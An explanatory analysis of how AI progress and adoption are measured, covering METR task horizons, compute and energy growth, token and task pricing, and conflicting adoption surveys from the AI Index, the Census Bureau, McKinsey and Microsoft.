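AI companies have begun to publish results on real tasks from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In the task-level breakdown, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

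In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data and similar data from Google to challenge METR's trend. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

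The gap is less damaging than its size suggests. Naam compares the companies' figures with an extrapolation rather than a horizon METR measured. METR measured a horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That ratio is within the range METR found when it compared contractors with maintainers, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If OpenAI's task lengths assume staff who know the work, as seems likely, much of the gap comes from basing task lengths on people with different levels of familiarity with the work.

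His point about the pace is stronger. A rough check is to place each of OpenAI's two groups of tasks at the logarithmic midpoint of its range and draw a curve like METR's through them. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These values lie outside the range of the two groups, so they are only indicative. OpenAI's agents seem to be solving many more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, the same pattern as in the flat curve of Opus 4.5.

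### Other kinds of task

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separately tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the institute's 2026 results were above the trend since 2024. The institute also put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Because the institute uses its own tasks, a fault in METR's suite is unlikely to explain the rapid growth in both. But METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks, so the agreement covers only a narrow range of work.

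METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons themselves are very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of many hours in programming could have one of minutes in another field.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the new AI tests that the models designed useful.

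Yet METR also rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing such tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A model could presumably clear this bar without being useful to METR's own researchers. The ratings still show improvement, but a few verbal grades from expert reviewers are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

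## Computing power, data and price

Developers train a model by passing huge amounts of data through specialised chips, and the finished model needs chips again whenever someone uses it, a stage called inference. Figures on chips, data and prices help readers judge whether developers can keep up the recent pace and who will be able to afford the results, but they can't show how capable AI is.

### What grew 3.3 times a year

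The 2026 AI Index reports that computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but it gives two descriptions of what this figure covers. The overview of the research chapter applies it to "the computing power behind these models", which sounds like the amount used to train them. The chart later in the chapter instead shows the total capacity of the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied. Stanford HAI puts this capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. The estimates rely on revenue data, financial disclosures and analysts' reports.

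The last quarter of 2025 adds only 0.5 million to the total, after 3.9 million in the quarter before, so its data are probably incomplete. Comparing third quarters avoids this problem:

| Third quarter of | Total capacity (million H100-equivalents) | Added over the year (million) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.19 | – | – |
| 2023 | 1.04 | 0.85 | 5.5 |
| 2024 | 4.98 | 3.94 | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 16.54 | 11.56 | 3.3 |

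The world added almost three times as much computing capacity in the latest year as in the year before, but the total grew by a smaller factor. Part of that drop comes from gaps in the data. The count starts in 2022 and leaves out older chips, so the first totals are too low and early growth looks too fast. Data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start only in 2024, which also inflates that year's growth. The latest factor is therefore the most reliable, and it happens to match the Index's figure of 3.3.

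Growth since the start of the chart is much less certain. Comparing the first and last quarters gives a rise of about 340-fold, or 4.7 times a year, whereas growth of 3.3 times a year would give only 88-fold over the same period. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekanın güncel durumunu açıklayan 12 grafik*, a Turkish news summary of the Index, reports that capacity has grown about 30-fold since 2021.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a single training run, has grown faster. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had increased by a factor of four to five a year for frontier models since 2010. If that rate continued and the total computing power of the world's AI chips kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, the largest training run would need a share of those chips that grew by 20% to 50% a year. This could continue for some time while the share is small, but not indefinitely. Longer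 runs help a little, because doubling the training time doubles the computation done on the same chips, but some leading models already take more than 100 days to train.

Training compute is also harder to determine than it used to be, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the details for several of their largest models. For these models, Epoch AI estimates compute from the hardware used and how long it ran, or calculates the number of operations from the model's design and training data. If neither is possible, it infers compute from the model's benchmark scores. These inferred figures aren't independent evidence of progress, because a higher score produces a higher compute estimate.

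Estimates of training emissions show how uncertain such figures can be. The Index puts carbon emissions from training xAI's Grok 4 at 72,816 tons, while DonanımHaber cites an Epoch AI analysis that allows for up to 140,000. An error that large hardly matters for a ten-year trend but could hide most of a year's growth.

### The count of notable models

Stanford HAI also tracks how many notable models appear each year, using a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. Epoch AI includes a model if it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or attracted many citations. According to the research chapter, developers released 102 such models in 2025, fewer than in 2024. Companies produced 93 of them (91.2%), and universities produced two on their own.

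The fall is less certain than the text suggests, because the chapter's chart of models by type of access appears to show a rise from 98 to 102. That chart may omit some models, so the full count for 2024 could have been higher than 102.

The count for a recent year also keeps changing. DonanımHaber's summary gives 94 models for 2025, 87 from industry and seven from elsewhere. The current text of the Index, which uses data from 22 April 2026, lists eight more. Some models become notable only once other researchers have cited them, so the count for the newest year will tend to be low at first. Industry's share is much more stable, at 93% in the earlier count and 91% in the later one.

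Even a complete count would measure pace poorly, because a minor release counts as much as a major one. A company that puts its effort into one very large model adds less to the total than a company that releases five small ones. On the access chart, the number of notable models fell from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024, the year the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster.

### How much text is left

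Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, and the available supply of high-quality text is limited. Leading researchers have said that developers have already used it up, a state known as "peak data". But Epoch AI's projections, which Stanford HAI cites, put the date between 2026 and 2032, under certain assumptions.

One possible substitute is synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Its usefulness depends on the stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text. Research in the 2024 edition of the Index suggested that a model can become much worse if synthetic data replaces the real data at this stage. Later work found that keeping some real data prevents this, but that adding more data does not necessarily improve the model.

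According to newer studies, mixing real and synthetic data can make pre-training five to ten times faster, but the resulting model is no better than one trained only on real data. Mixing therefore saves computing power but does not raise any limit that the supply of human text may place on model quality. Training on synthetic data alone has worked for small models and narrow tasks. Stanford HAI concludes that there is still no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pre-training.

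The results are better in post-training, when developers refine the model for particular tasks. In mathematics and programming, for instance, a model can produce many solutions and a program can keep the correct ones, so the developer needs little new human text. A shortage of text would therefore slow progress least in the fields where computers can check the answers. Most benchmarks cover these fields, so scores could keep rising quickly for a while even if progress elsewhere had slowed.

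Better selection of existing data also helps. The Index's main example is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with about 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Grok 4 has an estimated 3 trillion, yet Stanford HAI writes that the smaller model's results are comparable on several benchmarks, including a 2025 mathematics competition. "Comparable" is generous for that competition, since the accompanying chart shows 78.1% for Olmo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4, which means the smaller model gets three times as many answers wrong. Its score is still impressive for a model about one-ninetieth the size, and careful data selection is probably a large part of the reason.

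New text from the web is becoming less useful for training. A study by the firm Graphite, which the Index cites, estimates that AI systems have produced more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. Companies are turning to private sources instead, as Amazon did in May 2025 when it licensed material from the New York Times. Such deals add good text but raise its price, which favours the largest developers.

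### Electricity and money

AI data centres had a power capacity of about 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to New York state's peak demand. Stanford HAI estimates this by multiplying the rated power of the chips sold by about 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, power capacity grew 2.7-fold and computing capacity grew 3.3-fold, so most of the growth in computing power needed extra electricity. Computation per watt improved by about 25% over the year, in line with the tenfold improvement over a decade that the Index reports for leading chips.

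Extra electricity will be hard to supply at that rate. Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) cites a forecast by the International Energy Agency that all the world's data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. If AI power capacity grew 2.7-fold a year for two more years, AI data centres running at half load would use about as much electricity as the agency expects all data centres to use in 2030. Unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has so far, either the growth in computing power will slow sharply before 2030 or the forecast is far too low.

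Local opposition is another obstacle. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

The four largest American cloud and internet companies are on course to invest more than $720 billion this year, nearly five times as much as in 2023, according to Entrepreneur Middle East. Another fivefold rise over the next three years would bring their annual investment to about $3.6 trillion. Investors might pay for part of that if AI earned enough, but the AI100 panel concluded in its November report that AI "is not yet paying its way".

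### Do AI100 and the AI Index disagree?

Smith lists among the AI100 panel's conclusions that limits on scaling (using ever more data and computing power) are shifting the frontier towards reasoning. Constantin adds that new high-quality data are running short, that computing power for frontier models costs too much, and that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more in the next phase. The AI Index, published seven months earlier, states that capability "is not plateauing".

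These statements are compatible because AI100's is about one way of making progress and the AI Index's is about the combined result of all of them. Suppose that larger training runs add 8 points a year to some measure of capability and better methods add 6. If larger runs later add only 4 and better methods add 10, scaling has run into limits, but capability still rises by 14 points a year. Constantin's headline, that scaling "is running out of road", is therefore easy to misread as a claim that AI progress is ending.

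The AI Index and AI100 describe the same shortage of data, and the AI Index finds no full substitute for human text in pre-training. AI100's criticism about computing power concerns its cost. The 3.3-fold growth in the supply of chips doesn't contradict this, because a few companies can buy far more chips every year while the price of a frontier training run rises beyond what everyone else can afford.

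Recent scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index fit AI100's account fairly well. They have risen steadily since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, as expected if a new method were producing some of the progress that used to come from ever larger training runs. But training compute also kept growing in this period, so it is unclear from the scores how much each contributed.

Reasoning also needs chips, and a developer pays for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question, but pays for a training run only once. Stanford HAI notes that within months, answering queries can use more energy than training did. The shift AI100 describes therefore moves much of the computing cost from building models to using them.

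The AI Index's figures describe progress up to early 2026 and can't show how much longer better methods will make up for scarce data and expensive chips. If readers took the Index's word "accelerating" as a forecast, it would conflict with AI100, although AI100 doesn't forecast a plateau.

### From $20 to seven cents

Companies that sell access to their models usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The 2025 AI Index tracks the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. That price fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 by October 2024.

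The yearly rate follows from the 23 months between the two dates:

20 ÷ 0.07 = about 286

286^(12 ÷ 23) = about 19

The price fell to about one-nineteenth each year, or by about 22% a month.

The $0.07 figure is the price of a fixed level of performance, which the Index team defined by a score on the exam benchmark MMLU. That price was for a different, much smaller model that matched GPT-3.5's score, but a model can match GPT-3.5 on exam questions without matching it on everything else. Buyers who wanted the best model available in October 2024 paid far more. The figure also reflects what companies charged rather than what it cost them to run the models. Competition may have lowered sellers' profits or led some to sell at a loss, and such price cuts can't continue for long.

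Falling token prices matter most for simple jobs that an old model already did well, such as sorting messages by subject. A firm processing a million messages of 500 tokens each would have paid $10,000 at the earlier price and $35 at the later one.

### The price of a finished task

A buyer usually wants a correct answer or a working program, however many tokens it takes. If the buyer can recognise a failure and simply try again, the expected price is:

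price of a finished task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ chance of success

Suppose an older model uses 1,000 tokens per attempt at $10 per million, so each attempt costs one cent. A newer reasoning model costs $1 per million but uses 20,000 tokens per attempt, so each attempt costs two cents. The price per token has fallen by 90%, but the price per attempt has doubled. If the older model succeeds 20% of the time and the newer one 80%, a finished task costs on average 5 cents with the older model and 2.5 cents with the newer one. For an easy task on which both almost always succeed, the newer model would cost about twice as much.

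Agents that work in many steps can use up the saving even faster, because the model may have to process the whole record of the job at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 10,000 at the tenth, for a total of 55,000. A twenty-step job takes 210,000, almost four times as many. Sellers often discount text the model has already processed, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

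Energy figures suggest that this extra computation is substantial. Stanford HAI reproduces estimates by Jegham and colleagues (2025) for a prompt of about 1,000 tokens with an answer of similar length:

| Model | Energy per prompt (watt-hours) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort (2025) | 8.4 |
| GPT-5, medium | 13.1 |
| GPT-5, high | 21.9 |
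| GPT-5 mini, high | 14.9 |

Energy use per prompt fell by four-fifths from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort then used about 15 times as much as GPT-4o and three times as much as GPT-4. GPT-5 uses 2.6 times as much energy at high effort as at low effort. GPT-5 mini at high effort uses more than the full GPT-5 at medium effort, so a smaller model doesn't necessarily use less energy if it reasons for longer. These are outside estimates, and energy is only one part of the cost, but prices would eventually have to reflect a 15-fold difference.

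*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025) used the cost of running whole benchmarks to measure the price of reaching a given score. It found that for frontier models this price fell by a factor of about five to ten each year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. This is slower than the 19-fold yearly fall in the token example, though the two cover different models and tests. The fall is still very fast, so longer reasoning has not cancelled the saving for a buyer content with last year's performance.

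Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for about a threefold fall in this price each year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. This supports AI100's expectation that smarter algorithms can provide part of the progress, at least in making existing abilities cheaper. The researchers also found that much of the progress in top scores had come from models that cost more to run. A small firm that can afford last year's best results may therefore wait a long time before it can afford this year's.

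Token prices also leave out the cost of checking the output. In the example above, the newer model saves 2.5 cents on tokens per finished task, and it needs an average of 1.25 attempts where the older one needs five. If a person has to spend a minute reading each attempt, the newer model also saves an average of 3.75 minutes per finished task, which is worth far more than the 2.5 cents.

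## Surveys of people and firms

The AI Index relies mainly on surveys to measure how many people try AI, because falling prices make AI easier to try but don't measure how many people do. Its two best-known figures for AI use are 53% for the population and 88% for organisations, but each covers a narrower group than its label suggests.

### Where the 53% comes from

Stanford HAI writes that generative AI "reached 53% population adoption within three years" without naming a country. The takeaway then gives shares for Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, so the 53% looks like a world average, which would mean more than four billion users. Lynch (2026) uses almost the same words in *Inside the AI Index*, the institute's summary of the volume.

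The source does not support that reading. The number comes from a chart credited to the Project on Workforce at Harvard in the economy chapter. In a footnote, the sample is described as people aged 18 to 64 and the survey is identified only as "the RPS". This is the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers only the United States, as the Project on Workforce explains in *Generative AI Usage at Work and Home* (2024).

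The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming run the survey's AI questions and publish the results as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The Index team pools each year's waves, and the four from 2025 average 52.6%, so the 53% is almost certainly the 2025 average for working-age Americans. The 28.3% that the same takeaway gives for the United States comes from Microsoft's usage records instead.

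For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming told respondents that generative AI works in response to prompts and gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. They then asked employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and whether they used it outside their job. They counted anyone who answered yes to either question as a user. People who had never heard of generative AI, about a quarter of the sample in late 2024, skipped these questions and counted as non-users.

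The questions don't specify a time period, so the 53% doesn't measure either recent use or whether someone has ever tried the technology. Respondents decide for themselves how much use is enough to answer yes. In late 2024, almost a fifth of the users had not used generative AI in the previous week.

The respondents belong to a commercial online panel, which may attract people who are comfortable with technology. Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match official statistics and compare them with other surveys. One of these, from the Pew Research Center, sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. In that survey, 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, compared with 29% in the panel later that year, so the panel's estimate doesn't seem much too high.

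### A steady ten points a year

The survey has continued since the AI Index came out:

| Quarter | Share of US adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | Gain over a year earlier (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% | – |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% | – |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0% | – |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% | – |
| Q3 2025 | 54.5% | 9.9 |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9% | 9.6 |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9% | 9.9 |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | 9.9 |

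The yearly gain has stayed just under ten points, so use in the United States is spreading quickly but not accelerating. Quarterly gains vary more, from 1.4 to 3.9 points, but with about 5,000 respondents per wave, chance alone can move a single result by more than a point either way.

The level of use is less certain than the trend. The 2025 revision of the working paper *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put use in late 2024 at 39.6%, but the published version gives 45%, in line with the table. Comparing the older 39.6% with the latest 61.8% gives a rise of 22 points, whereas the revised series shows a rise of about 16.

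### The comparison with computers and the internet

To compare technologies from different decades, Bick and colleagues count the years since each one's first mass-market product. They date the personal computer from the IBM PC in 1981, the internet from 1995, when the American network behind it opened to commercial traffic, and generative AI from ChatGPT in 2022. Computer use was about 20% in the third year. Internet use rose from 20% in the second year to 60% in the seventh, which suggests about 28% in the third. Generative AI use reached 53% in its third year.

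The starting dates are debatable. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and counting from that year would make computer adoption look even slower. Bick and colleagues chose the dates partly from ChatGPT's answers, although ChatGPT is one of the products being compared. But moving the dates by a year or two wouldn't change the ranking. If the count for generative AI had started two years earlier, its use would have reached 53% in the fifth year, compared with around 44% for the internet in its fifth year.

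Generative AI's early lead over the computer came mostly from use outside work. In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, about a third of adults used generative AI outside their jobs, whereas only 5% used a computer at home in 1984. At work, 27% used generative AI and 25% used computers, and workers with degrees were about twice as likely as those without to use either. Generative AI has since moved ahead at work too. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts its use at work at 41% in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release.

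Cost probably explains much of the difference. A computer was expensive in 1984, and going online in 1995 required a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT has a free version that takes no technical skill and works on the phones, computers and internet connections people already have.

Adopting generative AI also takes less commitment than adopting the PC did. A family in 1984 had to spend a good deal of money on a computer, whereas people today can occasionally ask a chatbot a question for free. Search engines and social networks would be a fairer comparison because they were also free and ran on devices people already had, but the Index's chart includes neither. The claim that generative AI spread "faster than the PC or the internet" is accurate for the United States, but it is weak evidence that people find generative AI more valuable.

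### Why American surveys disagree

Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) gives a lower figure than Bick and colleagues for the same quarter, as expected, because Pew counts only chatbots and includes people over 64. Pew's figure was a third in 2024, but the real rise may be larger than it looks because the question changed. In 2024 Pew asked people whether they had *ever used* a chatbot, which includes those who tried one once and stopped. In 2026 it asked whether they ever use one.

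Some results are harder to reconcile. Edison Research found that weekly use rose from 52% of adults in February 2026 to 65% in May, according to PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026). That three-month gain is larger than the one Bick and colleagues find over a year, and Edison's weekly figure is higher than the 61.8% they report for use of any frequency in the same quarter. Ipsos, by contrast, found in *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* that frequent use among people familiar with the tools had been flat since November 2025.

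The companies word their questions differently and give different examples of AI tools, which may explain some of the difference between their results. A jump in one survey over a few months is weak evidence that adoption has sped up. The long series with unchanged questions is better evidence.

### Between 18% and 88% of firms

The AI Index's 88% for organisations comes from McKinsey's 2025 survey. At the end of that year, the US Census Bureau found that about 18% of American firms used AI. The table shows these figures alongside others from the same period:

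| Survey | What the percentage counts | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | US firms, each counted once | 18% | Allen |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | US firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | US workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% | Allen |
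| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | US firms, weighted by number of employees | 78% | Allen |
| McKinsey, 2025 | respondents worldwide whose organisation uses AI | 88% | Stanford HAI |

McKinsey surveys individuals rather than a representative set of firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest round, which 1,719 people in 97 countries answered online in May and June 2026. Of these, 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, although very few companies are that large. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of the world economy, which does not correct for company size.

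The respondents are also unusually likely to use AI. About 87% use it in their own jobs, more than twice the share of American workers who use generative AI at work. People who use AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about it, and they are more likely to work where others use it too.

The Census Bureau surveys a rotating sample of 1.2 million American businesses and gets about 20,000 responses in each two-week round. Every firm has the same weight in the results, and 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers.

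The share of firms that use AI can differ greatly from the share of workers employed by those firms. Suppose a town has 99 firms with 10 workers each and one with 1,000, and that the large firm and 17 of the small ones use AI. Then 18% of the firms use AI, but they employ 59% of the workers. Neither percentage measures how many of those workers use AI themselves.

Allen thinks the surveys probably disagree mainly because they sample different firms and count different units. The 32% figure from the Census Bureau's survey casts doubt on this, because it uses the same kind of weighting as the 78%, yet the weighting closes only 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys. Firm size doesn't account for McKinsey's result either. Dror Poleg's dashboard of Census data for August 2026 shows AI in use at roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest, still far below McKinsey's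 89% for 2026.

Much of the gap must therefore come from the questions and from who answers them. The Census Bureau asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty gives executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning, which can remind them of uses they would otherwise forget. Allen suggests that executives may also feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI, while firms in the Census survey may think the question is only about substantial use.

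About 10% to 11% of the Census respondents did not know whether their firm used AI. Even if all of those firms used it, the Census rate would rise only from 18% to about 29%.

Workers' answers suggest that the Census survey misses some AI use. If 41% of workers use generative AI for their jobs but only 32% work at firms that report using AI, many must use it at firms that report no use. The two surveys don't cover exactly the same workers, so the size of this group is uncertain. The Census rate is still the best estimate of how many American businesses consider themselves AI users. McKinsey's 88% applies to organisations like those whose staff answer its surveys, so the AI Index should not have shortened the description to "organizational adoption".

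### The Census Bureau's new question

Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements could reasonably answer no. In November 2025, the Bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", which includes marketing, accounting and other office work.

The reported rate of AI use rose as soon as the survey question was reworded. The Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, gives 10% for September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3% for November under the new one. Under the old wording, the rate had taken more than a year and a half to rise from 4.6% to 10%. A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a sharp rise in late 2025 that comes mostly from the new wording.

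The change in wording affected industries differently, so multiplying the older figures by a fixed factor would not correct the chart. According to Allen, the new wording raised the rate by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing, where firms apparently used AI more in the office than on the production line. It also changed the pattern by firm size. Firms with one to four employees were among the most likely to use AI under the old question, along with the largest firms, but are clearly behind the larger firms under the new one.

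Changes within each series are more reliable. Under the old wording, adoption grew by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025. Under the new wording, it stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts the rate on 3 May at 19.8%. That is a modest rise from 17.3% in November, but the new series is too short to show whether growth has sped up.

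McKinsey has changed its definition of AI adoption as well. In 2017 an organisation had to use AI in a core part of its business or at scale. From 2020 it only had to have adopted AI in one business function, and since 2025 that use has had to be regular. The share of respondents reporting AI use rose from 78% in 2024 to 88% in 2025 even though the newest definition sounds stricter, so the rise is probably real among McKinsey's respondents. The share was 89% in 2026, so the question, like a saturated benchmark, cannot measure much further growth.

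### Agents and earnings

The questions about depth of use are more informative. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 44% of respondents whose organisations use AI said their organisations were at least scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% reported scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27%, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

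In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said that AI had contributed any amount to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, the same share as in 2025. About 6% credited AI with at least 5% of those earnings and also called its value "significant", while 80% said that it had made them more productive themselves. These are personal impressions, not measurements. McKinsey sells advice on AI and so has a commercial interest in reporting gains, which makes the flat earnings figure more credible.

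In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Even so, 39% now expect a reduction in the year ahead.

### The four in five students

The AI Index states in its first takeaway that "4 in 5 university students now use generative AI", but in its thirteenth that over 80% of American high school and college students use AI for school-related tasks. Lynch uses the second version, which is safer to quote because it specifies the country, includes high school students and limits the use to schoolwork.

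Neither takeaway gives the size of the sample or the period the question covered. A combined figure for high schools and colleges could also hide a large difference between them. The figure is evidence that AI use is common among American students, but not that four in five university students worldwide use it.

### Hours of use and unnoticed AI

An adoption rate counts someone who uses AI once a month the same as someone who uses it all day. Allen reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% used it daily. Over the year, daily use grew by 32% and use of any frequency by 31%, so the share of users who used it daily hardly changed.

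Other surveys also find that far fewer people use AI daily than use it at all. According to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026), Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that half used AI at work but only 13% did so daily. Personal use may be changing faster than use at work. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who used AI daily for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who never used it for them fell from 51% to 38%.

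Hours of use would measure the spread of AI better than a count of users, but people have to estimate their hours from memory. Bick and colleagues calculated that generative AI assisted between 1% and 5% of all American working hours in late 2024, when more than a quarter of workers used it. Poleg's *Using Generative AI, and Saving Time With It* covers newer waves of the survey, through the second quarter of 2026. By then, nearly four in ten employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, but the share of working hours it assisted was still rising slowly.

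Surveys also miss AI that people don't recognise or think to mention. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries above their search results. Only about half use chatbots, so at least about one adult in ten reads AI-written text without using a chatbot. Many of them would probably answer no to Bick and colleagues' questions, which describe generative AI as something that responds to prompts. Firms can also overlook AI. The owner of a small shop may not know that its accounting software uses machine learning to sort receipts, and so may tell the Census Bureau that the business uses no AI.

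## Usage records from AI providers

AI companies record AI use as it happens, so their logs avoid the problems of memory and wording that affect surveys. But the logs count devices, accounts or conversations, and turning those counts into a share of a population requires several assumptions. Microsoft has published the most detailed method for doing this, and the AI Index takes its country rankings from the results.

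### From Windows logs to a share of the population

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe how Microsoft makes its estimate. They start with anonymised records from computers and tablets that run Windows, more than a billion of them according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). For each country they calculate:

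AI user share = share of Windows users who use AI × share of people with a computer or tablet × mobile factor

A person counts as an AI user under this measure if their Windows device visits any of 19 services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Midjourney and Microsoft's own Copilot. The Polish news report *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe*, from Forsal.pl, notes that one visit in the period is enough.

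The researchers leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity a month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that this threshold applies to all recorded activity, not just time spent on AI tools. It removes people who hardly use their Windows computers, which raises the estimated share who use AI. That is sensible if those people mostly browse on a phone, but less so if they are rarely online at all.

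Many people also refuse to share their data with Microsoft, especially in parts of Europe. If a country's opt-in rate is below the global average, the researchers blend its figure for AI use with the world average. The two count equally when the opt-in rate is half the global average. This makes estimates from small samples less erratic, but it also lowers the estimates for countries where AI use is high and many people refuse to share data.

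The next step adjusts for people without a computer. The researchers estimate the number of computers and tablets in each country from the count of Windows devices and Windows' market share, then divide by the number of people aged 15 to 64. They rescale this ratio so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets a factor of 0.1 and the country at the 90th percentile gets 1. If those two countries had 5 and 85 devices per 100 people, a country with 45 would get a factor of 0.55, and the country with 5 would get 0.10, twice its actual ratio. The "share of people with a computer" in the formula is therefore closer to a position on a scale than to a measured share.

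Finally, the researchers add phones. They assume that the ratio of mobile to desktop AI use matches the ratio for internet traffic in general, and that using AI on a computer and using it on a phone are statistically independent. An invented country shows how the steps combine:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Windows users who visited an AI service | from the logs | 24% |
| Correction for a low opt-in rate | half of 24% plus half of a world average of 16% | 20% |
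| People who use AI on a computer | 20% × 0.55 | 11% |
| People who use AI on a phone | 11% × 1.5 | 16.5% |
| People who use AI on either | 11% + 16.5% − (11% × 16.5%) | 25.7% |

The last step affects the total more than it seems to. If everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the total would be 16.5% instead of 25.7%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that people who use AI on one device are probably more likely to use it on the other, and that their estimate may be slightly too high as a result. In this example, the error could reach nine percentage points, though the overlap is unlikely to be complete.

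Other simplifications lower the result. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the measure leaves out AI features built into other software. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* adds that the measure only partly captures use on Apple devices. It is hard to tell which errors are larger, and the balance probably differs by country. Changes over time are more reliable than levels, because the factors for devices and phones change slowly and most of the change comes from the logs.

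### People without internet access

Microsoft's quarterly reports list internet access among the adjustments, but the formula has no separate term for it. The formula accounts for offline people indirectly through the device factor, which is low where few people own computers. Misra and colleagues use internet access directly only in a second version of the measure, which divides the AI user share by the share of people online. This raises Zambia's figure from 12% to 34% and Pakistan's from 10% to 33%.

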